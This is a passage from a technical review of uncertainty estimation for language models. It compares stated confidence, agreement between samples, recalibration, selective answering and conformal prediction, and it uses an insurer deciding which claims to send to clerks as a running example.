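| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the hybrid score with two samples ranked answers better than either signal alone with eight samples. The same held for 14 of the 17 individual tasks, all except the AIME problems, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and law.

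On average, self-consistency did not catch up with stated confidence even with eight samples, but it did on AIME, physics, engineering and law. Law is the most useful case because stated confidence barely worked there. With eight samples, its AUROC was only 0.594, while self-consistency reached 0.668. The hybrid score reached 0.681, so it adds little to self-consistency for legal questions when eight samples are available.

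The advantage in mathematics is less certain than it appears in the table. It again depends heavily on the 60 AIME problems, and gpt-oss-20b got 96% of them right, leaving two or three errors, far too few to measure a ranking. Without AIME, the two-sample hybrid's gain over one stated confidence falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in each of the other areas. The hybrid then scores 0.816 and eight stated confidences score 0.812, practically a tie. The two-sample result is better supported in science, where the differences are several times the resampling noise and no small test dominates.

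### Why the weights hardly matter

Del and colleagues varied the weight λ from 0 (only stated confidence) to 1 (only self-consistency). The AUROC was nearly the same over a wide range of λ and fell only near the ends.

Ties probably explain this, because a small weight on either signal is enough to break the ties left by the other. With two samples and equal weights, a disagreement lowers the hybrid score by 25 points. Stated confidence would have to be 50 points higher to offset that, and models rarely state values that far apart. The hybrid score therefore ranks nearly all the unanimous answers above nearly all the split ones, and stated confidence orders the answers within each group. Raising λ to 0.8 leaves that order almost unchanged. All the unanimous answers tie when λ is exactly 1, because stated confidence drops out, and the many answers rated 95% tie when λ is 0, because agreement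 drops out.

Del and colleagues found that the rank correlation between stated confidence and self-consistency started low and rose with the number of samples, K, which fits the shrinking gains from the hybrid score. The correlation was lowest in mathematics, where combining the two signals helped most.

A user who only wants to rank answers can therefore start with equal weights and skip the tuning. The choice of λ matters a great deal to anyone who reads the score as a probability. For example, changing λ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the score of an answer with 50% agreement and 95% stated confidence from about 73% to 59%.

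### The price of another run

On science questions, a second run of the model raised the AUROC by 0.064 over a single stated confidence. The next three runs together added 0.013, and the three after that added 0.005.

Suppose each run costs the insurer 20 cents, and a clerk's review still costs $10. For a thousand claims, a second run adds $200, the price of 20 reviews. Going from two runs to eight adds another $1,200, the price of 120 reviews, and improves AUROC by about 0.02. The insurer would probably do better to spend that $1,200 on clerks, though this could change if runs were cheaper or mistakes more expensive. Separate requests can run in parallel, so extra samples may add little waiting time.

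Del and colleagues also compared the second attempt with spending the same money on a judge that rates the first. The second attempt improved the ranking much more. It can reach a different answer, whereas the judge rereads the same chain of reasoning.

Agreement between samples may add less when a model reasons at length. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort and compared the two at equal token usage on mathematics, physics and psychology. Self-consistency was much worse at separating correct from incorrect answers at high effort. Both settings used the same trained model, so training can't explain the difference. During a long chain of thought, the model may already try and reject alternatives that would otherwise appear as different answers in separate samples.

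### Results that favour agreement

Studies of ordinary models had found that agreement between answers was a better signal than stated confidence. Nan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on two sets of mathematics problems and one of factual questions, and self-consistency beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score in every comparison. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on grade-school mathematics was 0.824 for self-consistency and 0.663 for stated confidence. On the factual questions, the figures were 0.693 and 0.641. The paper lists identical stated-confidence results for both models on the harder mathematics set, probably because of a copying error, but self-consistency also did better in the other comparisons. The gap seems to have narrowed or reversed in reasoning models, partly because they state their confidence better, as Yoon and colleagues found in 2025.

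*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It used five samples per question from each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Among the existing methods it tested, answer entropy was generally the strongest, stated confidence was inconsistent, and the spread of the embeddings was usually the weakest. For DeepSeek R1 on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.759 for answer entropy, 0.603 for stated confidence and 0.546 for embeddings.

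However, this test favours agreement, because Chaudhury and colleagues count a question as unreliable unless all five sampled answers are right. If a question has only one right answer, any disagreement means that at least one sample is wrong, so answer entropy can't wrongly flag a question as unreliable. It errs only when all five samples agree on a wrong answer. Stated confidence has no such advantage. Del and colleagues asked whether the majority answer was right, which is closer to what a user needs to know. The poor result for embeddings depends less on this choice, since they were applied to the same five samples. That result supports exact grouping wherever the answers are short.

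### Rewording the question between samples

Repeated sampling measures how a model responds to one wording of a question, which can mislead if the model is sensitive to wording. Suppose it answers "A" 95% of the time to one wording and "B" 95% of the time to another. If we take ten samples of either wording, nearly all of them will usually agree, even though the model has no stable answer to the question. Taking five samples of each wording would reveal the split.

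Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this idea with the total fixed at 12 samples, measuring disagreement by the spread of the answers' embeddings. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, 12 samples of one wording gave an AUROC of 0.835, and three samples of each of four wordings gave 0.874. For Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. Llama 2 Chat's base model scored 0.875 with one wording and gained less than 0.01 from rewording. The base model's answers also depended less on the wording, so there was less for rewording to correct. All three models are old, and none is a reasoning model.

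Rewording can also change the question. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tried four methods, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with more detail. One question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version asks about transformations "through enzyme secretion". Both options that mention enzymes are wrong, so the new wording may lead the model to a wrong answer.

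Rewording the questions lowered accuracy in their tests. Mistral 7B correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions in their original wording, 62% with synonyms and 53% with heavier paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning. They report large gains in calibration, but their baseline was a single answer with an assumed confidence of 100%, which almost any sampling method would beat. The relevant baseline is the same number of samples of the original question.

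### A test against plain repeated sampling

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues made that comparison for reasoning models in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They sampled ten answers per question from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The questions came from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate subjects; the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE); and SynthPAI, a set of synthetic Reddit posts for which the models had to guess the author's gender. Four models, three datasets and three measures (ECE, Brier score and log loss) make 36 comparisons.

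Verbalised confidence did not significantly improve on plain repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Rewording produced three significant improvements and three significant declines. The table averages the published results over the four models.

| Dataset | Accuracy, repeated sampling | ECE, repeated sampling | ECE, verbalised confidence | ECE, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthPAI | 59% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
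| SuperGPQA | 53% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HLE | 15% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

All three methods were badly overconfident. Adding accuracy and ECE as before gives an average share of about 85% for the majority answer on HLE, but that answer was right only about 15% of the time. The models' repeated answers agree far too often on these questions, which the 2025 comparisons had not tested. The study doesn't include the same models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the excess agreement comes from that training.

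Two of the three deteriorations under rewording occurred when DeepSeek-R1-32B reworded the SuperGPQA questions for itself. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its Brier score and log loss got worse. But its ECE improved from 0.33 to 0.28, because its answers became so scattered that agreement dropped even further than accuracy. Reporting the ECE without the accuracy would have made the rewording look successful. Biéchy and colleagues suspect that the new wordings had damaged the questions.

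Rewording the questions raised the average entropy of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15 on SynthPAI, from 0.18 to 0.20 on SuperGPQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 on HLE. Its answers seem to depend little on how a question is worded, so the problem that rewording is meant to solve was largely absent. A user can check whether rewording is useful by sampling answers to just a hundred questions with and without it. If agreement is the same, there is no reason to reword.

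Rewording used 63% more tokens than repeated sampling. Verbalised confidence used 135% more, because each answer needed a second request to rate it.

ECE and Brier score improved sharply over the first few samples and little after about five. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the majority share is always 100% with one sample, and the small-sample bias then shrinks as K grows. Log loss improved more slowly, but it is not very informative here because it mostly reflects how many questions never got a right answer in ten samples. For those questions, Biéchy and colleagues replaced the right answer's zero probability with a tiny number, which gave a penalty of about 34.5.

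Biéchy and colleagues also propose a method that alters prompts to weaken the effect of alignment training. The version with the most gains significantly improved calibration in 18 of the 36 comparisons.

### Reconciling the two studies

Del and colleagues found stated confidence very useful, while Biéchy and colleagues found that it added nothing to repeated sampling. Both can be right, because they measured different things. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on each of 100 questions, but half of the answers are wrong. The model states 95% confidence for the right answers and 85% for the wrong ones. Self-consistency is 100% for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE is 0.50. Averaging the two gives hybrid scores of 97.5% for the right answers and 92.5% for the wrong ones. These rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the AUROC rises to 1, but the ECE falls only to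 0.45.

The studies also used stated confidence in different ways. Biéchy and colleagues asked for it in a separate session and combined the ratings by a formula from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*:

score = (sum of the confidences in the majority answer) / (sum of all the confidences)

This method weights each sample's vote by the model's stated confidence in it. If the model states the same confidence for every sample, the result is the same as plain self-consistency. If all the samples give the same answer, the score is 100%, even if the model stated only 60% confidence in each.

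| Ten samples | Self-consistency | Hybrid score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, each rated 95% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| All agree, each rated 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Seven agree, all ten rated 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Seven agree, rated 90%; the other three rated 50% | 70% | 80% | 81% |

The weighted vote therefore ignores stated confidence when the samples are unanimous, which is when the hybrid score relies on it most. When a model rates its minority answers lower, the majority answer's share of the vote also moves towards 100%. This is reasonable if the majority is right, but it makes an overconfident model's calibration worse. That may have happened with GPT-5.6 Luna on HLE, where the ECE rose from 0.57 to 0.69 while accuracy hardly changed. The result from Biéchy and colleagues is evidence against combining the ratings this way, but much weaker evidence about the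 hybrid score, which they didn't test.

The tests also differed in difficulty. Average accuracy in the tests by Del and colleagues ranged from 66% in the humanities to 90% in mathematics, far above the 15% on HLE. When Biéchy and colleagues tried their four models on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was about 95% and the ECE of repeated sampling was about 0.04. A model that always claimed certainty would have had about the same ECE. Excess agreement that shows up on a hard test can therefore go undetected on an easy one.

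Biéchy and colleagues also allowed less reasoning than Del and colleagues, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply instead of 60,000. They excluded replies that ran over the limit. The share excluded was similar for every method, so their comparison between methods is fair, but their absolute figures cover only replies that finished within 4,096 tokens.

If an insurer wants to send its most doubtful claims to a clerk, the results of Del and colleagues support using two samples, each with a confidence stated in the same reply, and a hybrid score with equal weights. If it wants to read the score as a probability, the results of Biéchy and colleagues are more relevant. They support using about five plain samples rather than a weighted vote or rewording, but the resulting share still needs correcting against known answers, especially on hard questions. Neither study measured the calibration of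 the hybrid score, so it needs the same correction before the insurer treats 80% as a four-in-five chance.

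## Correcting the scores and setting a threshold

A score that is predictably too high can still be useful. The insurer can check its graded test answers to see how often answers with a given score were right, and use that success rate instead of the score. This works for stated confidence, self-consistency and hybrid scores, and it needs nothing from the provider.

### A table of success rates

The simplest correction is a lookup table. Suppose the model stated 95% confidence in 200 held-out answers and 150 of them were right. The next time it states 95%, the insurer should report 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 69% and 81%. With only 20 answers, the standard error would be about 10 points.

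Tables suit black-box scores because these take few values. Rare values have to share a row with their neighbours.

The insurer should build the table from one half of its graded answers and test it on the other half. A table with one row per score always has an ECE of zero on the answers used to build it, even if its rows are noisy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested several corrections this way. For Llama-3.2-3B, a table of success rates lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.568 to 0.147 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. It raised the ECE from 0.176 to 0.232 on MMLU, perhaps because some rows contained too few answers.

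### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling replaces the table with a smooth curve that has only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of the stated confidence, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Logistic regression finds the a and b that best fit the grades. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.37, a stated 99% becomes 87%, 95% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 58%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the insurer has to cap the confidence first, for example at 99%. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids the need for a cap by fitting the regression to the confidence itself instead of its log-odds.

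The temperature correction of 2022 is the special case of Platt scaling with b = 0. Dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't move a score from above 50% to below it, so a temperature can't correct a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this on eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, fitting each correction to 200 graded multiple-choice questions. The smallest model was right on 22% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The best temperature left its ECE at 0.283, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.276 for any temperature, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.060.

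Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate doesn't fall as confidence rises. It starts with the observed success rate at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels where the rate falls. If 28 of 40 answers at 80% confidence are right (70%) but only 36 of 60 at 85% confidence are right (60%), both levels get the pooled rate of 64%.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it also fits more of the noise. In the four comparisons in *Wired for Overconfidence*, Platt scaling always had the lower ECE, for example 0.008 against 0.075 on PopQA. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found Platt scaling the most consistent method for confidence expressed in words. Shen found the two about equal on ECE, but isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence values to about five. The resulting ties matter to a user who needs a ranking.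 Platt scaling is therefore a sensible default for a few hundred graded answers.

The number of errors in the sample matters more than its size. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected scores for five open-weight models on mathematics problems, and 50 graded answers were enough to bring large improvements. Easy problem sets needed more, because a small sample of them contains few confident mistakes. If the insurer's model is wrong on 5% of claims, 50 graded claims will contain two or three errors, which is too few to fit a correction. Ma, Schell and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. The insurer would then have to reweight the answers, as with any oversampled test.

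Platt scaling can go wrong when the model makes few errors, as one of their own fits shows. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 94% of a set of simple word problems right, and Platt scaling of its self-assessment produced a slope a of −0.30. A negative slope reverses the ranking, so the answers the model rated highest got the lowest corrected confidence.

### Correction doesn't improve the ranking

If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, every cut-off on the old scores has a matching cut-off on the new scores that accepts the same answers, so the AUROC stays the same. Gemma 3 12B, another of the models that Shen tested, was right on 89% of a set of school science questions, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. A perfect correction would give nearly every answer a confidence of about 89%, which wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

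A large fall in ECE can hide this problem. Ma, Schell and colleagues asked a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 whether its answers to grade-school problems were correct, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.315 to 0.016, but the fitted slope was only 0.054. If the slope applies to the log-odds, as in the formula above, raising the raw score from 50% to 99% raises the corrected score only from 61% to 67%. The model was right 65% of the time, so the correction mostly replaced its scores with its average accuracy.

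Correction is most useful when a score ranks answers well but has the wrong scale. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found this in Qwen3-4B, whose token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.806 and an ECE of 0.163 over seven tasks. They fixed the scale by retraining the model, which an API user can't do.

The ranking can improve if the insurer uses information besides the score. The 200 answers at 95% might include 100 on motor claims, 90 of them right, and 100 on water-damage claims, 60 of them right. A single table gives all of them 75%. Separate tables give 90% for motor and 60% for water damage, so most of the errors are in the group with the lower score. Splitting the table leaves fewer answers in each row, so this is worth doing only for a few large categories that the insurer chooses in advance.

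### Choosing which answers to accept

In selective answering, a user accepts the model's answer when the score is above a cut-off and otherwise refers the question to a person. A lower cut-off means fewer referrals but usually a higher error rate among the accepted answers. Plotting that rate against the share of answers accepted shows the trade-off at each cut-off.

In the insurer example, a clerk's review costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $200. The insurer grades the model's answers on 1,000 claims. The model's stated confidence was 100% on 500 claims (10 wrong), 98% or 99% on 200 (8 wrong), 95% on 200 (50 wrong) and below 95% on the other 100 (50 wrong). The table assumes that clerks catch every error.

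| Lowest confidence accepted | Share of claims accepted | Error rate among accepted claims | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None accepted | 0% | – | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.0% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 98% | 70% | 2.6% | $3,600 | $3,000 | $6,600 |
| 95% | 90% | 7.6% | $13,600 | $1,000 | $14,600 |
| All accepted | 100% | 11.8% | $23,600 | $0 | $23,600 |

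The best cut-off is a stated confidence of 98%. A review costs $10 and prevents a $200 loss if it catches an error, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. An insurer that took the stated confidence at face value would therefore accept everything from 95% up, and would pay more than twice as much as with the 98% cut-off. If clerks missed a fifth of the errors, a review would prevent only $160 of loss per error on average, and the chance of an error at which it breaks even would rise to about 6%.

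The insurer should compare the 5% with the error rate of each group rather than the average over all accepted claims. It could accept 60 of the claims at 95% confidence and still have an average error rate of 4.3%, but each of those claims would cost $50 on average, compared with $10 for a review.

The group of claims scored at 98% or 99% had 8 errors in 200, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and it's uncertain whether accepting these claims is right. But even at 8%, accepting a claim costs only $6 more than reviewing it.

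Some users have to keep the error rate below a fixed limit. The observed rate is too optimistic for this, because the user chose the cut-off using the same answers. Shen calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each possible cut-off, making the bounds stricter to allow for the number of cut-offs. He then takes the lowest cut-off whose bound is within the limit. With four possible cut-offs and 95% confidence overall, the insurer's 18 errors in 700 claims give a bound of about 4.3%, compared with the observed 2.6%.

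Such guarantees require a lot of data or a very good model. With 200 graded questions per task, Shen could certify an error rate below 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, and below 10% for none. Even if a model makes no errors in the sample, it takes 59 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

A question can also be referred to a document search instead of a person. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when its confidence was low. On trivia questions, this gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the lookups.

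### Conformal prediction from sampled answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability. The user chooses a target, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at least that often. Many versions need token probabilities, but *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that sampled answers can replace them. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a simple version based on ranks. With 99 graded questions and a target of 90%, it works as follows.

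1. Sample ten answers to each graded question, group those that mean the same, and rank the groups by size.
2. Score each question by the rank of the right answer. The score is 1 if the right answer is the most frequent, 2 if it comes second, and infinite if it never appears.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n questions and a permitted failure rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
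4. For a new question, sample ten answers and return every answer whose rank is no higher than the threshold.

If the right answer ranks first for 80 questions, second for 12 and third for 4, and never appears for 3, the 90th smallest score is 2. The insurer therefore gets the two most frequent answers to each new question, or one if all ten samples agree.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when we sort all 100 scores together. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its agreement is uncalibrated, but it requires enough graded questions. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) shows that with n graded questions, a permitted failure rate below 1/(n + 1) forces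 the set to contain every possible answer, so a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 graded questions.

Ranking answers loses the difference between a nine-to-one vote and a six-to-four vote. Su and colleagues score each answer by its frequency, and distinguish answers with the same frequency using the entropy of all the samples and similarity to the most common answer. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point would take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction needs only the order of the scores, so 20 or 30 samples can be enough. On trivia questions with Llama 2 13B, and a target of including a correct answer 80% of the time, their prediction sets contained 2.19 answers on average, compared with 2.25 for a standard method that used token probabilities.

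The counting argument assumes that the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probability of any result. A random sample of recent claims satisfies this if next month's claims are similar. Hand-picked difficult claims don't, and neither do claims graded with an earlier version of the model. *SConU* (2025) tests whether each new question fits the graded set and sets aside those that don't.

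The guarantee is also an average over questions. If motor claims make up four fifths of the questions, 90% coverage overall could mean 98% on motor claims and 58% on the rest. The guarantee doesn't mean that a set with a single answer has a 90% chance of being right. It also averages over possible graded samples. With 99 questions in the sample and no ties, the coverage a user actually gets varies by about 3 points from one sample to another.

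Some recent methods are designed specifically for reasoning models. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the step that combines several sampled chains of reasoning into one answer. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) builds sets that must contain a right answer backed by valid reasoning, and abstains if no setting meets the target. This second method needs token probabilities and the reasoning text, so it doesn't work with most closed models.

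### When the right answer never appears

A set built from samples can't contain an answer that the model never gave. In the example above, the right answer was missing for 3 of the 99 questions. If the insurer asked for 98% coverage, the threshold would be the 98th smallest score, which is infinite, so no set of sampled answers would be large enough.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable failure rate as the number of such questions divided by n + 1, here 3%. Its rule for choosing a threshold adds 1 to the number of failures to allow for the new question, so in practice the limit is 4%. In tests with five models and six datasets, coverage typically fell short when the target was stricter than the estimated limit, and otherwise stayed at or close to the target. Taking more samples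 lowered the limit, but by less and less.

If the insurer dropped the three questions from the graded set, the guarantee would cover only questions for which the right answer appears among the samples, and nobody can recognise these in advance. *MiRD* (2026) treats the two kinds of failure separately, first bounding the chance that no sample is right and then controlling the chance that the filter removes every right answer.

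In Mouzouni's results, with a 90% target, the sets for GPT-4.1 contained the right answer for 95.6% of grade-school mathematics problems but only 83.8% of MMLU questions. For 15.2% of the MMLU questions, none of 20 samples was right. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model's limits rather than to the method. However, if the graded questions included a similar share of such cases, their infinite scores should have made the threshold infinite, but the paper reports a threshold of 2. With an infinite threshold, the procedure as defined would have returned no set or listed all four options.

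Reinforcement learning probably makes this problem worse. If training makes a model's samples agree even when they're wrong, the right answer appears less often among them. When all ten samples agree on every question, each set contains only one answer, so the sets' coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. The excess agreement that Biéchy and colleagues found on hard questions therefore makes the right answer unlikely to be among the samples. Conformal prediction is more useful when a model's samples are split among a few answers.

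### When to repeat the correction

A correction is specific to one model, prompt, group of settings and mix of questions. The insurer should redo it after a change in the model version, the prompt, the reasoning effort, the number of samples or the kinds of claim it receives. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of graded items, rerunning it after any change of provider, model version or settings, and scheduling further checks, for example every quarter. A fixed set can reveal a change in the model, but the insurer must grade new claims to detect a change in the kinds it receives.

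Reusing a correction on a different model or different problems can be worse than using none. Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction to Qwen3-4B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same mathematics problems, which raised Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.62. For Llama, a correction fitted on easy problems helped on hard ones, but one fitted on hard problems did harm on easy ones. Cut-offs can also transfer badly. Shen applied cut-offs chosen on science questions to TruthfulQA, and all five models exceeded the 20% limit on errors by 1 to 31 percentage points.

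If only the overall success rate has changed, a simple adjustment may be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a formula that adds the change in the log-odds of the overall rate to the log-odds of each score. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the log-odds fall by 0.81, and a corrected confidence of 75% becomes 57%. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers each get the same spread of scores as before. The guide suggests estimating the new rate using 50 to 200 graded examples. With 50, the standard error would be almost 6 points.

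How quickly a correction stops working depends on what changes. *Continual Calibration* (2026) kept an old conformal threshold while training Llama 3 8B on further tasks. On programming problems, coverage (the share of prediction sets containing a working solution) fell by 25 percentage points. Resetting the threshold with 200 examples reduced the loss to 2 points. According to the paper, coverage can collapse before accuracy does, so an old threshold can fail while accuracy remains steady.

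Time alone may have a less regular effect. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that, contrary to expectation, calibration did not get steadily worse as the training data aged. In one test, the models predicted too few clicks on some days and too many on others. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when the predictions were off, but sometimes made them worse. Neither study measured stated confidence or agreement in a reasoning model behind an API, so they give no timetable for the insurer.

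Clerks see only the claims that the model was unsure about, so the insurer's daily work won't reveal the decay. The insurer should also send them a random sample of accepted claims. At an error rate of 2.6%, 200 such claims should contain about five errors. A dozen would be strong evidence that the cut-off no longer works.

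## Errors that neither stated confidence nor agreement reveals

Suppose the insurer samples ten answers on each of 100 claims, and all ten agree on 80 of the claims. Clerks check those 80 answers and find 68 right and 12 wrong. All 80 have the same agreement score, so accepting only unanimous answers still leaves 15% of the accepted answers wrong. If the model also states 95% confidence in all 80, no cut-off on either score can separate the wrong answers from the right ones. A correction based on past results would lower the agreement score from 100% to 85%, which is accurate on average but doesn't identify which 12 answers are wrong.

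### What more samples can show

Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If ten samples agree, we can be 95% confident that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time. A hundred agreeing samples raise the bound to 97%. More samples might reveal disagreement on a few of the 12 errors, but if the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, even a thousand samples will only show that it gives that answer consistently.

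Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a stable preference for one wrong answer can fully explain a model's agreement on wrong answers. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent answers from those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in another run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have shifted with the wording.

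Stated confidence is slightly better than agreement at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that four ordinary models gave in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy distinguished these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The low scores follow almost by definition, since an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. The probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. It therefore gave some indication of the repeated errors, but not enough to find most of them.

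### How often unanimous answers are wrong

The rate depends heavily on question difficulty. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, sampled reasoning models five times per question on the American law school admission test. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined unanimous votes on four sets of medical questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew ten samples from Claude models on 48 GPQA questions and counted agreement of 80% or more.

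| Test | Source | Questions with agreement | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (GPT-5) | Ku | 93% | About 1% at most |
| MedQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 59% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | *Unanimously Wrong* | 59% | 18% |
| MedMCQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 55% | 22% |
| GPQA (Claude Opus 4.7) | Ding | 88% | 36% |
| MedXpertQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 29% | 79% |

Ku's description of the strongest models' errors as deterministic is only partly right for GPT-5. The model got 28 of 1,037 questions wrong on its first sample, and taking the majority answer from five samples corrected 18 of them. More sampling is unlikely to fix the other ten.

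The 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 is probably too high. Its majority answer was right on only 58% of Ding's questions, whereas Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got at least half its samples right on 66% of GPQA (Althoubi, 2026, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*). Ding's 48 questions may have been unusually hard, and some reference answers look wrong. On one question, every model answered D, but the answer key lists B.

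Althoubi's main experiment compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on GPQA, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes often got wrong. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. These differences come from writing out the reasoning, not from the training stage, because both modes use the same weights. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset significantly beat a plain majority vote.

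### Asking a different model

A second model can catch an error that appears in all of the first model's answers, provided the second model doesn't make the same error. Estimates of how often models share errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on a multiple-choice leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

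The two figures have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions the larger Llama model got right, while the 60% is a share of only the questions both models got wrong. The insurer needs to know how often the second model also gets a question wrong when the first one does and how often the two then give the same wrong answer.

Of the 80 unanimous claims, 12 are errors. If the second model also gets half of those 12 wrong, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and gets 90% of the other 68 claims right, the two models will disagree on about eight of the errors and seven of the right answers. The error rate among the claims on which they agree is then about 6%, compared with 15% among all 80. If the second model instead gets ten of the 12 wrong and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, comparing the models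 reveals only about three of the errors.

The 87% figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which measured how often models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of difficult patient cases, most of the seven systems tested chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models were unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science questions, or four after excluding two cases.

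Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger proportion of the apparent errors of better models. A tester should therefore check the key wherever several models agree against it.

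Shared error is even harder to measure in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. However, two perfect forecasters who both gave a 70% chance of rain would have the same error whether or not it rained. The correlation therefore includes uncertainty in the events as well as shared mistakes.

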